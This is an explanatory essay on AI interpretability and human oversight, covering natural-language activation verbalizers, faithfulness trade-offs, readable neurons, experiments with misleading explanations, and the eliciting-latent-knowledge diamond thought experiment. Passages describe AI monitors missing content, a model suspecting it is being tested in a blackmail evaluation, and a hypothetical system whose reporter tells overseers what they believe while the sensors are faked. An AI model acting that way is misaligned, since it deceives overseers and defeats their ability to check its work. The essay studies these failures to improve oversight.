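Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier words, which helped on most of their tests. One exception was a test of determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which they could check because they had also run each question without the hint. Neither the extra activations nor training beyond the first 100 rounds improved the NLA's performance on this test. Karvonen and colleagues had similarly found that NLAs didn't help readers predict the effect of editing a prompt. Perhaps one activation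 contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. On some other tests, such as identifying how the model had solved a mathematics problem, performance rose early in training and then declined while reconstruction continued to improve.

Dingeto recommends changing the model that needs explaining. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors while that model is in training and penalizes it if they can't recover certain chosen information from its activations:

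total loss = ordinary language loss + w × error of the predictors

The number w sets how much the second part counts. A bank, for instance, could choose the postcode flag so that a new probe could later read it from the model's activations and check the NLA's claims about it. In the artificial models, newly trained NLAs described the chosen information almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44% to 46% of the words the NLA produced were true, compared with almost none without RECAP. The probes were much more accurate than the NLA's text, so Dingeto advises trusting the probe when the two disagree.

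RECAP covers only information chosen in advance, and developers can't add it to a finished model without further training. It also guarantees only that the information is present in the activation. When Dingeto altered that information, the model's behavior hardly changed. The bank could confirm that its model had recorded the postcode flag and still not know whether the flag had caused the refusal.

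Šekrst and Geld suggest a check for that remaining question. An auditor edits a claim about what a state does and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting claims about what a state does separately from those that only identify a state, and testing them more strictly when a mistake would have serious consequences. This seems the most practical proposal for an NLA that already exists, though someone has to work out what each claim predicts.

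### Anthropic's view in December 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety work that could be useful within about 18 months over its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

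Part of the difficulty is the amount of text an NLA generates, which can reach about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging made it easier to notice when a model was inventing a fact, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up at only one position.

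A monitor that checks only a sample of words can also miss what a model writes openly. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected Claude's suspicion that it was being tested less often than Claude wrote about it. The 50 sampled words often fell outside the short passages where Claude voiced this suspicion, and it didn't appear even in the descriptions for neighboring words.

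## Whether faithfulness and interpretability must trade off

Many researchers assume that an explanation becomes easier to understand only by becoming less faithful. LIME, the method that fits a simple model around one prediction, has a trade-off of this kind written into it. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain a model f at an input x, LIME searches a set of simple models for the g that minimizes

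L(f, g, near x) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f's outputs, with inputs near x counting most. Ω(g) measures how complex g is, for example by counting the non-zero weights in a linear formula or the levels in a decision tree.

Suppose we want to explain the output of f(x) = x² near x = 1 using only a straight line. If LIME counts only inputs very close to 1, the best line is 2x − 1. This line gives 1.20 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21, but it gives 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

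"x²" is exact everywhere and has only one term, while the line has two. LIME couldn't return it because we allowed only lines. At least in this case, the apparent trade-off between accuracy and simplicity came from the explanations we allowed, not from the function.

### The argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin thinks the problem goes deeper than the choice of method, and writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

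1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would equal the model.
2. The model is too complicated for anyone to understand.
3. So any explanation that people can understand differs from the model somewhere.

Rudin also argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can rely on it in a particular case without knowing which cases it gets wrong.

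Wood-Doughty and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to check whether one of their linear models agrees with the network on a patient before using it to explain that patient's hospital code. They also found the linear models' explanations more convincing than the network's own. A classifier rated 65 of 99 passages highlighted by the linear models as informative, compared with 48 from the network's attention weights. However, checking that the models agree on one output doesn't show whether they reached it for the same reason, which was the difficulty with ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores.

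Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns Rudin's argument into a theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a model f is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. If an explanation g has a Kolmogorov complexity more than a small constant below K(f), g and f must differ on at least one input.

To prove this, suppose that g and f agreed on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

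The theorem is correct, but one wrong answer among trillions would satisfy it. In a second result, Rao tries to show that when a function's yes-or-no outputs are random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

This can't be right as stated. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries. A program that stored all but the last 1,000 entries and answered "no" for the rest would be shorter than the table and wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs. Rao's calculation does work for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table, so a very short explanation of a patternless function will be badly wrong. But a bank trains a network on past loans because it expects repayment to follow some pattern.

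### Testing the premises

The second premise can hold for a model's weights without holding for the function they compute. The loan network has 40,000 weights, but the function it computes can be described in one line. This is consistent with Rao's framework, because a function with a short program has an equally short perfect explanation.

Rudin accepts such cases too, but says that nobody would then need the original model. The bank should indeed replace its network with the formula, though somebody has to find the formula first. But in accepting these cases, Rudin also concedes that a network can have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful.

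Rao also calculates how long an explanation might need to be if a model's output changes smoothly. The method divides the space of inputs into small cubes and lists one output for each. If the output changes no faster than the input and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, two inputs require 64 cubes and ten inputs require about a trillion. Lists of this length are enough for any such function, but many functions can be explained more briefly, such as a loan formula with ten inputs that would fit on one line.

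No program can compute K(f) for every model, so failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. Length is also an imperfect measure of readability. A telephone directory has no short description, but anyone can look up a number in it. A few lines of code can also produce digits with no pattern that anyone can see.

The first premise depends on what counts as an explanation. Rudin means a separate model that copies most of the black box's behavior, and Rao means a function that gives an output for every input. The statement "Without the postcode flag, we would have approved your application" fits neither definition, because it correctly answers one question about one application and gives no prediction for anyone else's.

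Rudin has doubts about such statements because the smallest change that reverses a decision can differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 of debt might be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. This is a fair complaint about how useful the statements are, but they are still true.

An explanation can even cover every case without being wrong about any, because leaving out information is different from adding an error. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to differ from its model somewhere because it loses information, but "More debt always lowers your score" is true of the loan network for every applicant. The statement is vague because it doesn't say how much the score falls, and it would fit countless other networks equally well. Causal abstraction, the framework for testing explanations with interventions, likewise allows a simple algorithm to leave out most of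 a network's detail and still describe the network exactly at the algorithm's own level.

A narrower version of Rudin's argument still holds. If a function has no short description, no short account can correctly predict all its outputs. A readable account must therefore either omit some outputs or get some wrong, and an honest explainer can choose to omit some.

Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. That would be a problem for a law requiring banks to publish a readable copy of every model. Banks would have to explain much less under a law requiring the true reason for each refusal.

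### What a shorter proof costs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured such a trade-off. They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The networks did this with a single attention component. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention the network gave it by about 3.4, and the network then copied whatever it attended to. Given 20, 50, 31 and 47, for example, it would give 50 about 40 times as much attention as 47, so it would answer 50.

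Gross and colleagues used this account to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. The simplest proof doesn't use the account and consists of running the network on all 16,777,216 inputs. A shorter proof requires running it only on simplified inputs with at most three different numbers, because the network's structure guarantees that success on the right set of these implies success on the rest. The shortest proofs use the whole account and assume the worst case for the network wherever the account leaves something out.

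| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the account | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole account without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the proof establishes less of that accuracy with each step. The first step makes the proof about four million times shorter, yet lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step lowers it by much more.

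The last two rows differ because of a trick for combining parts of the network. Suppose one part contributes 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B. The total is always 10. Taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, even though the two zeros never occur together. Adding the second part's average in each case to the first part before taking the worst case gives the correct total of 10. The researchers knew where to use this trick because they understood which parts of the network varied and which hardly did. It doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

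They also compared proofs of the same length on different networks, and the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplification was closer to what the network did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a good explanation as one that improves the available combinations of proof length and guarantee strength. So there is a trade-off at any given level of understanding, but a better explanation can improve one without worsening the other.

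Some of the trade-off may be unavoidable, though. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each simplification caused only a small error. But a proof that assumed these errors combined in the worst possible way overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude, which made its guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, people could run the network to confirm that the errors stay small, but couldn't briefly explain why.

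This is the best evidence here for a real trade-off, although it comes from tiny networks doing one artificial task. Proof length also measures computing time rather than reading time, since nobody would read through two million operations.

### When a falsehood is useful

Some philosophers question whether errors in an explanation are always defects. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the law still predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well and helps people see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods".

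Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this idea to defend post-hoc explanations. Critics call them rationalizations because they come from a separate system that works quite differently from the AI model. Fleisher replies that scientists' idealized models also misrepresent what they describe. On this view, an explanation can help someone understand an AI model adequately without matching it perfectly or using a similar algorithm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin similarly, pointing out that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

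But some simplifications do harm, as Sullivan shows with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. One of its simplifications, later dropped, attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but the one in the Dutch model did harm because people were using the model to decide who was responsible, and the falsehood changed the answer.

The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose that 5% of applicants live in flagged districts, and the bank explains its network with a formula that leaves out the flag:

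score = 0.5 + 0.2 × income − 0.3 × debt

This formula matches the network exactly for the other 95% of applicants, so its fidelity is at least 95%. All of its errors concern applicants in flagged districts. Rudin worries that nobody knows which explanations are wrong, but here it would be a problem in itself that the wrong ones always go to the same group of people.

A defender of idealization could say that a good idealization omits only what makes no difference to the question. That seems right, but someone has to find out what makes a difference. Physicists can do this by comparing the gas law with real gases. The bank can do it by running its network with and without the flag, but it first has to think of running that test.

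It also helps to say how far an idealization can be trusted. For example, the false claim "f(x) equals 2x − 1" can be replaced with the true claim "f(x) is within 0.01 of 2x − 1 when x is between 0.9 and 1.1", which is hardly more difficult to read. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that people can gain justified understanding from bounded approximations even if they can't get a complete and true explanation.

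This is a better defense than arguing that falsehoods can be useful, because a reader who knows the limits doesn't have to believe anything false. For x², we can work out the limits with algebra, since the gap between the curve and the line is exactly (x − 1)². For a large network, researchers usually have to estimate the limits by running the network on many inputs, and the estimate may not hold for inputs unlike those they tried.

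### Models built to be read

Rudin's own solution is to use a model that people can read, so that the explanation and the model are the same thing. To find one, an algorithm can search for the model that minimizes

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × its size

This resembles LIME's formula, but it measures errors in predicting real outcomes rather than in matching another model. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including. Any trade-off is now between readability and predictive accuracy, and Rudin argues that there is often little or none for data with meaningful columns, such as age and income.

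An algorithm called CORELS used this approach on the Broward County data and produced the following rules:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS. A 19-year-old man with a clean record can see that they classify him as a risk solely because of his age and sex, and he can object to that.

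Readable models can end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and fixing these led to significant improvements.

All this is convincing for loans and parole, where the input is a table. It is less helpful for images, where Rudin admits that interpretability is much harder to define, and for conversation, which nobody has managed to produce with a short list of rules.

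In larger networks, designers often make only one part readable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of networks that answer a question by first writing a small program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". The program is easy to read, but a separate neural network carries out each step, with little guarantee that it does what the step's name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations from supposedly readable models to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. The CORELS rules would pass easily because they are the whole model.

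Developers can also make a large network somewhat easier to read without completely redesigning it. RECAP does this with an extra penalty during training. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* reports an earlier attempt that replaced the simple non-linear function inside the network. After the change, a larger share of neurons responded to something people could name, with little or no loss of performance, but there were signs that it had also made some other features even harder to find.

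### Neurons that may already be readable

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that ordinary networks don't need this kind of help. Most researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If neurons are readable after all, researchers can study the network itself instead of substitutes such as sparse autoencoders.

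In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. These improvements were originally meant to help deep networks learn, so in this case performance and interpretability improved together.

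Cammarata also thinks that many apparently unrelated responses have a common origin. For instance, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

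In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only this description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

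In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). The neuron's existing automated label doesn't include "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1%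 of the time or less.

Readable labels alone would be weak evidence, because people also find patterns in random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with BERT. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions shown in the photographs. The lesson is to test each finding against a specific alternative. A neuron's description can beat random text fairly easily, because even a vague label can pick out the right topic. Using the description to repair the damage from disabling the neuron gives better evidence, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each word.

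*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, an older image network, where explanations based on neurons were both less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the main directions in which the activations vary. Cammarata also found that older designs were harder to read, so the two findings are compatible. The AlexNet result suggests that choosing better units, whether or not they are neurons, can make an explanation both more complete and easier to understand.

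So far, the neurons have had mixed success in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that using the neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training.

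*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. It asks for the same tests on gibberish, on new patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, and on prompts written to defeat its safeguards. These requests are reasonable, because people most need explanations when a model does something unexpected. How well the findings apply to the leading companies' private models is also unclear. The 2.9% increase in error is an average, so it can hide a rare behavior that depends on weak activations, much as 95% fidelity could hide the bank's postcode flag.

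A complete account of a language model would be long even if every neuron had a perfect label. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons. At one line per neuron and fifty lines per page, the labels alone would fill over 20,000 pages, and the account would still have to explain how the neurons affect one another. An auditor who wanted to know why the model refused a particular loan would have to work out which few of those labels were relevant.

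## The argument that human oversight needs both

Suppose a loan officer reviews the bank model's refusals before the letters go out. The officer can let a refusal stand, overturn it, or ask the bank to switch off the model, and gets an explanation of each refusal to help with this. The argument for making that explanation both faithful and interpretable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer must be able to tell when to accept a system's output, when to correct it and when to stop the system.
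2. An explanation helps only if the beliefs it gives the overseer are true of the system.
3. It helps only if the overseer can form those beliefs with the skill and time available.
4. So an explanation that serves oversight must be faithful and interpretable, at least in the claims that bear on the decision.

An officer deciding whether the postcode flag caused a loan to be refused needs a true statement about the flag's effect. A false statement about where the network stores the flag would do no harm, because the officer doesn't need that information.

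Even if the premises are true, an overseer might manage without any explanation, and an explanation with both properties might still not help.

### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on results. Doctors have sometimes made mistakes by relying on explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

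A hospital could use an AI model the way doctors use lithium, which they prescribe because it has been shown to work, even though its mechanism isn't fully understood. The hospital would test the model against the usual standard of care, allow it only for tasks on which it did well, and keep measuring its accuracy. A doctor could then decide from the model's record when to accept its diagnoses, without knowing anything about its reasoning.

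Supporters of this approach point out that a readable model harms patients if it misses more cases of a disease. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that prioritizing interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. An accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but its test results might also change their minds.

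Testing is a real alternative when outcomes arrive soon and new cases resemble the tested ones. It works less well for loans, because the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Accuracy also isn't the only concern. If people in flagged districts do default more often, using the postcode flag could improve the model's score on an accuracy test.

Somebody also has to decide what to test. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the hospital records it had learned from, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But if a hospital had used its predictions to decide who needed intensive care, patients with asthma could have died.

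Advocates of testing rightly reply that hospitals should test a model on the decision they want it to support, but someone first has to notice that predicting deaths under normal care is different from deciding who needs care. Knowing what a model relies on helps people find the tests it might fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with their three-bathroom apartment test case this way.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasons

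*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and highlights one. Finding a route might take a long time, but anyone can quickly follow the highlighted line and see whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the AI found it.

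They compiled 29 results from studies in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations, and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The pair did not do better in 21 of the results, but did in the other eight. In three of those eight, the pair also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The remaining five involved solving mazes or answering questions, and in all five the explanations let people check the answer.

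The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and the studies' results were already known. New studies would test the theory better.

If the theory is right, the premise that explanations must be true of the system is too strong. Fok and Weld give the example of people who solve a problem by intuition and then justify the answer with a careful argument. The argument doesn't describe how they found the answer, but it can still show that the answer is right. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 is false, but the method it describes does show that 36 + 59 is 95.

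This exception applies to beliefs about the answer, not to beliefs about the system. An officer can check a model's total for an applicant's debts by adding them up, but can't check a prediction that the applicant will default, because two people can submit identical applications and only one may repay. The officer also can't tell from the application form whether the postcode counted against the applicant in the model's prediction.

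Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and suggest that explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing models. People need to form beliefs about the system to do that work, and false beliefs will mislead them.

Checking an answer can also be inconclusive. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the maze might still have another route that works. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest, a route to that exit isn't enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld expect that people would also need to see the shortest routes to the other two.

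An overseer who can tell when to accept an AI's answer will still sometimes accept a wrong one. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person only 60%, the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure. We should therefore judge overseers by whether they made a sensible decision with the information they had, not by whether each decision turned out well.

### Good judgment and false beliefs

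Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how misleading explanations affect law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. The model predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released, and its rules used race and gender. In an earlier survey, the students had named these as the top two features such a model should not use.

In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

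| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation without race, gender or two relevant facts about a defendant's record | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation without race or gender, but with those two facts | 98.2% | 88% |

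(The two facts were whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had previously missed a court date.)

Each row covers only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and the students only had to say what they would do. But the difference is very large. The misleading explanations worked even though the experimenters had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

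Nearly all the students who saw the real rules rejected the model, and their reasons show that they cared about race and gender. The others applied the same standard to a false description of the model and reached the opposite conclusion, so the students' judgment wasn't the problem. This is good evidence that explanations need to be true of the system when people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

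The explanation that included race and gender shows why the argument covers only claims that bear on the decision. It disagreed with the model on about 1% of cases but was right about what the students cared about. Students who saw it trusted the model about as little as those who saw the model's own rules.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore different explanations of the model, including explanations of how it treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but it seems wise to let overseers ask their own questions, because otherwise whoever writes the explanation chooses what to leave out.

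### A warning that clinicians didn't use

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps could protect clinicians from a biased model. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

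Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-rays the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

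| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as those showing low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers considered these maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. But the maps made no statistically significant difference to how much the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy.

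This supports the premise that the overseer must be able to form the right beliefs from an explanation. The right belief here was that the model was using the patient's age to diagnose pneumonia, but the heat map showed only a highlighted area. To reach that belief, the clinician had to recognize that the area showed bone and connect low bone density with age. A written sentence could have stated the belief directly, but the experiment tested only heat maps.

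Some clinicians may have understood the maps and followed the model anyway. The accuracy figures don't separate them from clinicians who didn't understand the maps.

The maps may also have helped more than the estimated 2.3 percentage points with the biased models, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. At the top of that range, they would have undone more than half of the harm. The experiment was an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. Still, these maps were meant to make the errors obvious, and real errors will often be subtler.

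An explanation must also be quick enough to understand in the time available. A loan officer who reviews 120 refusals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including reading the application. An explanation that takes ten minutes to understand won't help that officer, even if they could follow every word.

### True, readable and still not enough

In the apartment experiments, people who saw a short and completely accurate formula were worse at correcting the model's biggest mistake, so an explanation that is both faithful and interpretable doesn't guarantee better oversight.

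Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied a related problem with 1,626 participants. Earlier experiments had often used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve just by agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

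On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights explaining the answer reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

This research did not directly test explanations that are both faithful and interpretable. The highlights in the main study came either from LIME, which only approximates the model, or from one of the researchers, who chose convincing phrases without considering how the model worked. People also wrote the explanations for the logic questions.

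A smaller pilot study came closer to testing both properties. It used a linear model of beer reviews and chose the highlighted words by the model's own weights, so the highlights were directly connected to its calculation. Explaining only the predicted answer again slightly helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But the test still wasn't clean, because some participants found the highlights confusing.

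A faithful and interpretable explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, because models can make mistakes for reasons that look good. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If a model wrongly labels the review positive, a faithful explanation might highlight the praise. Someone who sees that highlight may accept the label without reading to the end.

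Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for the opposite answer, as well as for the AI's own, whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to follow the AI in those cases but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. When the AI was highly confident, people saw evidence only for its answer and still had to catch its mistakes.

Some experiments with specialists have found benefits from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

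*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant.

So explanations can help, but the gains in these two studies are small. An overseer also needs to know enough about the task to recognize a bad reason, and to compare the explanation with the rest of the evidence. In the bank's case, even with a perfect explanation of the postcode penalty, the officer still needs the authority to overturn refusals.

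### One reporter knows, the other pleases

So far, the experimenters have known the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a hypothetical case in which the overseers don't know the answer and can't easily find out.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions predicted to produce footage people like. Many possible plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of them, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place.

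If the predictor correctly predicts this footage because it has worked out that someone will tamper with the camera, then information about the tampering must be somewhere in its internal state. The overseers therefore add a reporter, which uses that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. It could learn to do this in two ways:

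- A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

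| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage | The diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last row. If all the training cases are like those in the first two rows, both reporters get perfect scores, and training might produce either one.

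Adding cases like the last row could make things worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get five wrong because the footage is fake. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 995. Training would then favor the reporter that repeats people's mistakes.

The human simulator's answers are clear and convincing, but they repeat what people already believe, so people can't catch its errors by checking the answers against their own beliefs. An overseer who asks it whether the camera is trustworthy learns nothing new.

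More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support using them, but they worry that a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool every sensor. The Alignment Research Center also invited other proposals, and its *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator seems likely to fail this test because it ignores most of that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers for choosing between stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without describing it, just as a heat map can depend on a network's weights without explaining the network's answer.

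This thought experiment doesn't establish that real training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible way for a method to fail is enough for them to reject it. They also simplify how the predictor and the people reason. But the difficulty doesn't depend much on those details, because whenever people label explanations by what they believe, a system can do well by learning their beliefs.

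Researchers can sometimes get around this by staging cases in which they remove the diamond, fake the footage, and train the reporter with the correct answer. This would expose a reporter that simulates someone who has seen only the footage. But the new training could produce a reporter that simulates someone who knows about the staged tricks, and it could still fail when the AI finds a trick nobody thought of.

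### AI monitors as readers

An AI monitor could read every chain of thought or every arrow in an attribution graph, which no loan officer has time to do. Limits on human skill and time could then matter less, because the officer would need to understand only the monitor's summary.

But that summary is also an explanation, and it has to be true of both the monitor's evidence and the model. If people train the monitor by rewarding summaries they find convincing, it could become another human simulator. It would describe the network clearly in the officer's own terms, and the officer would have no way to check that description against 300 nodes of an attribution graph.

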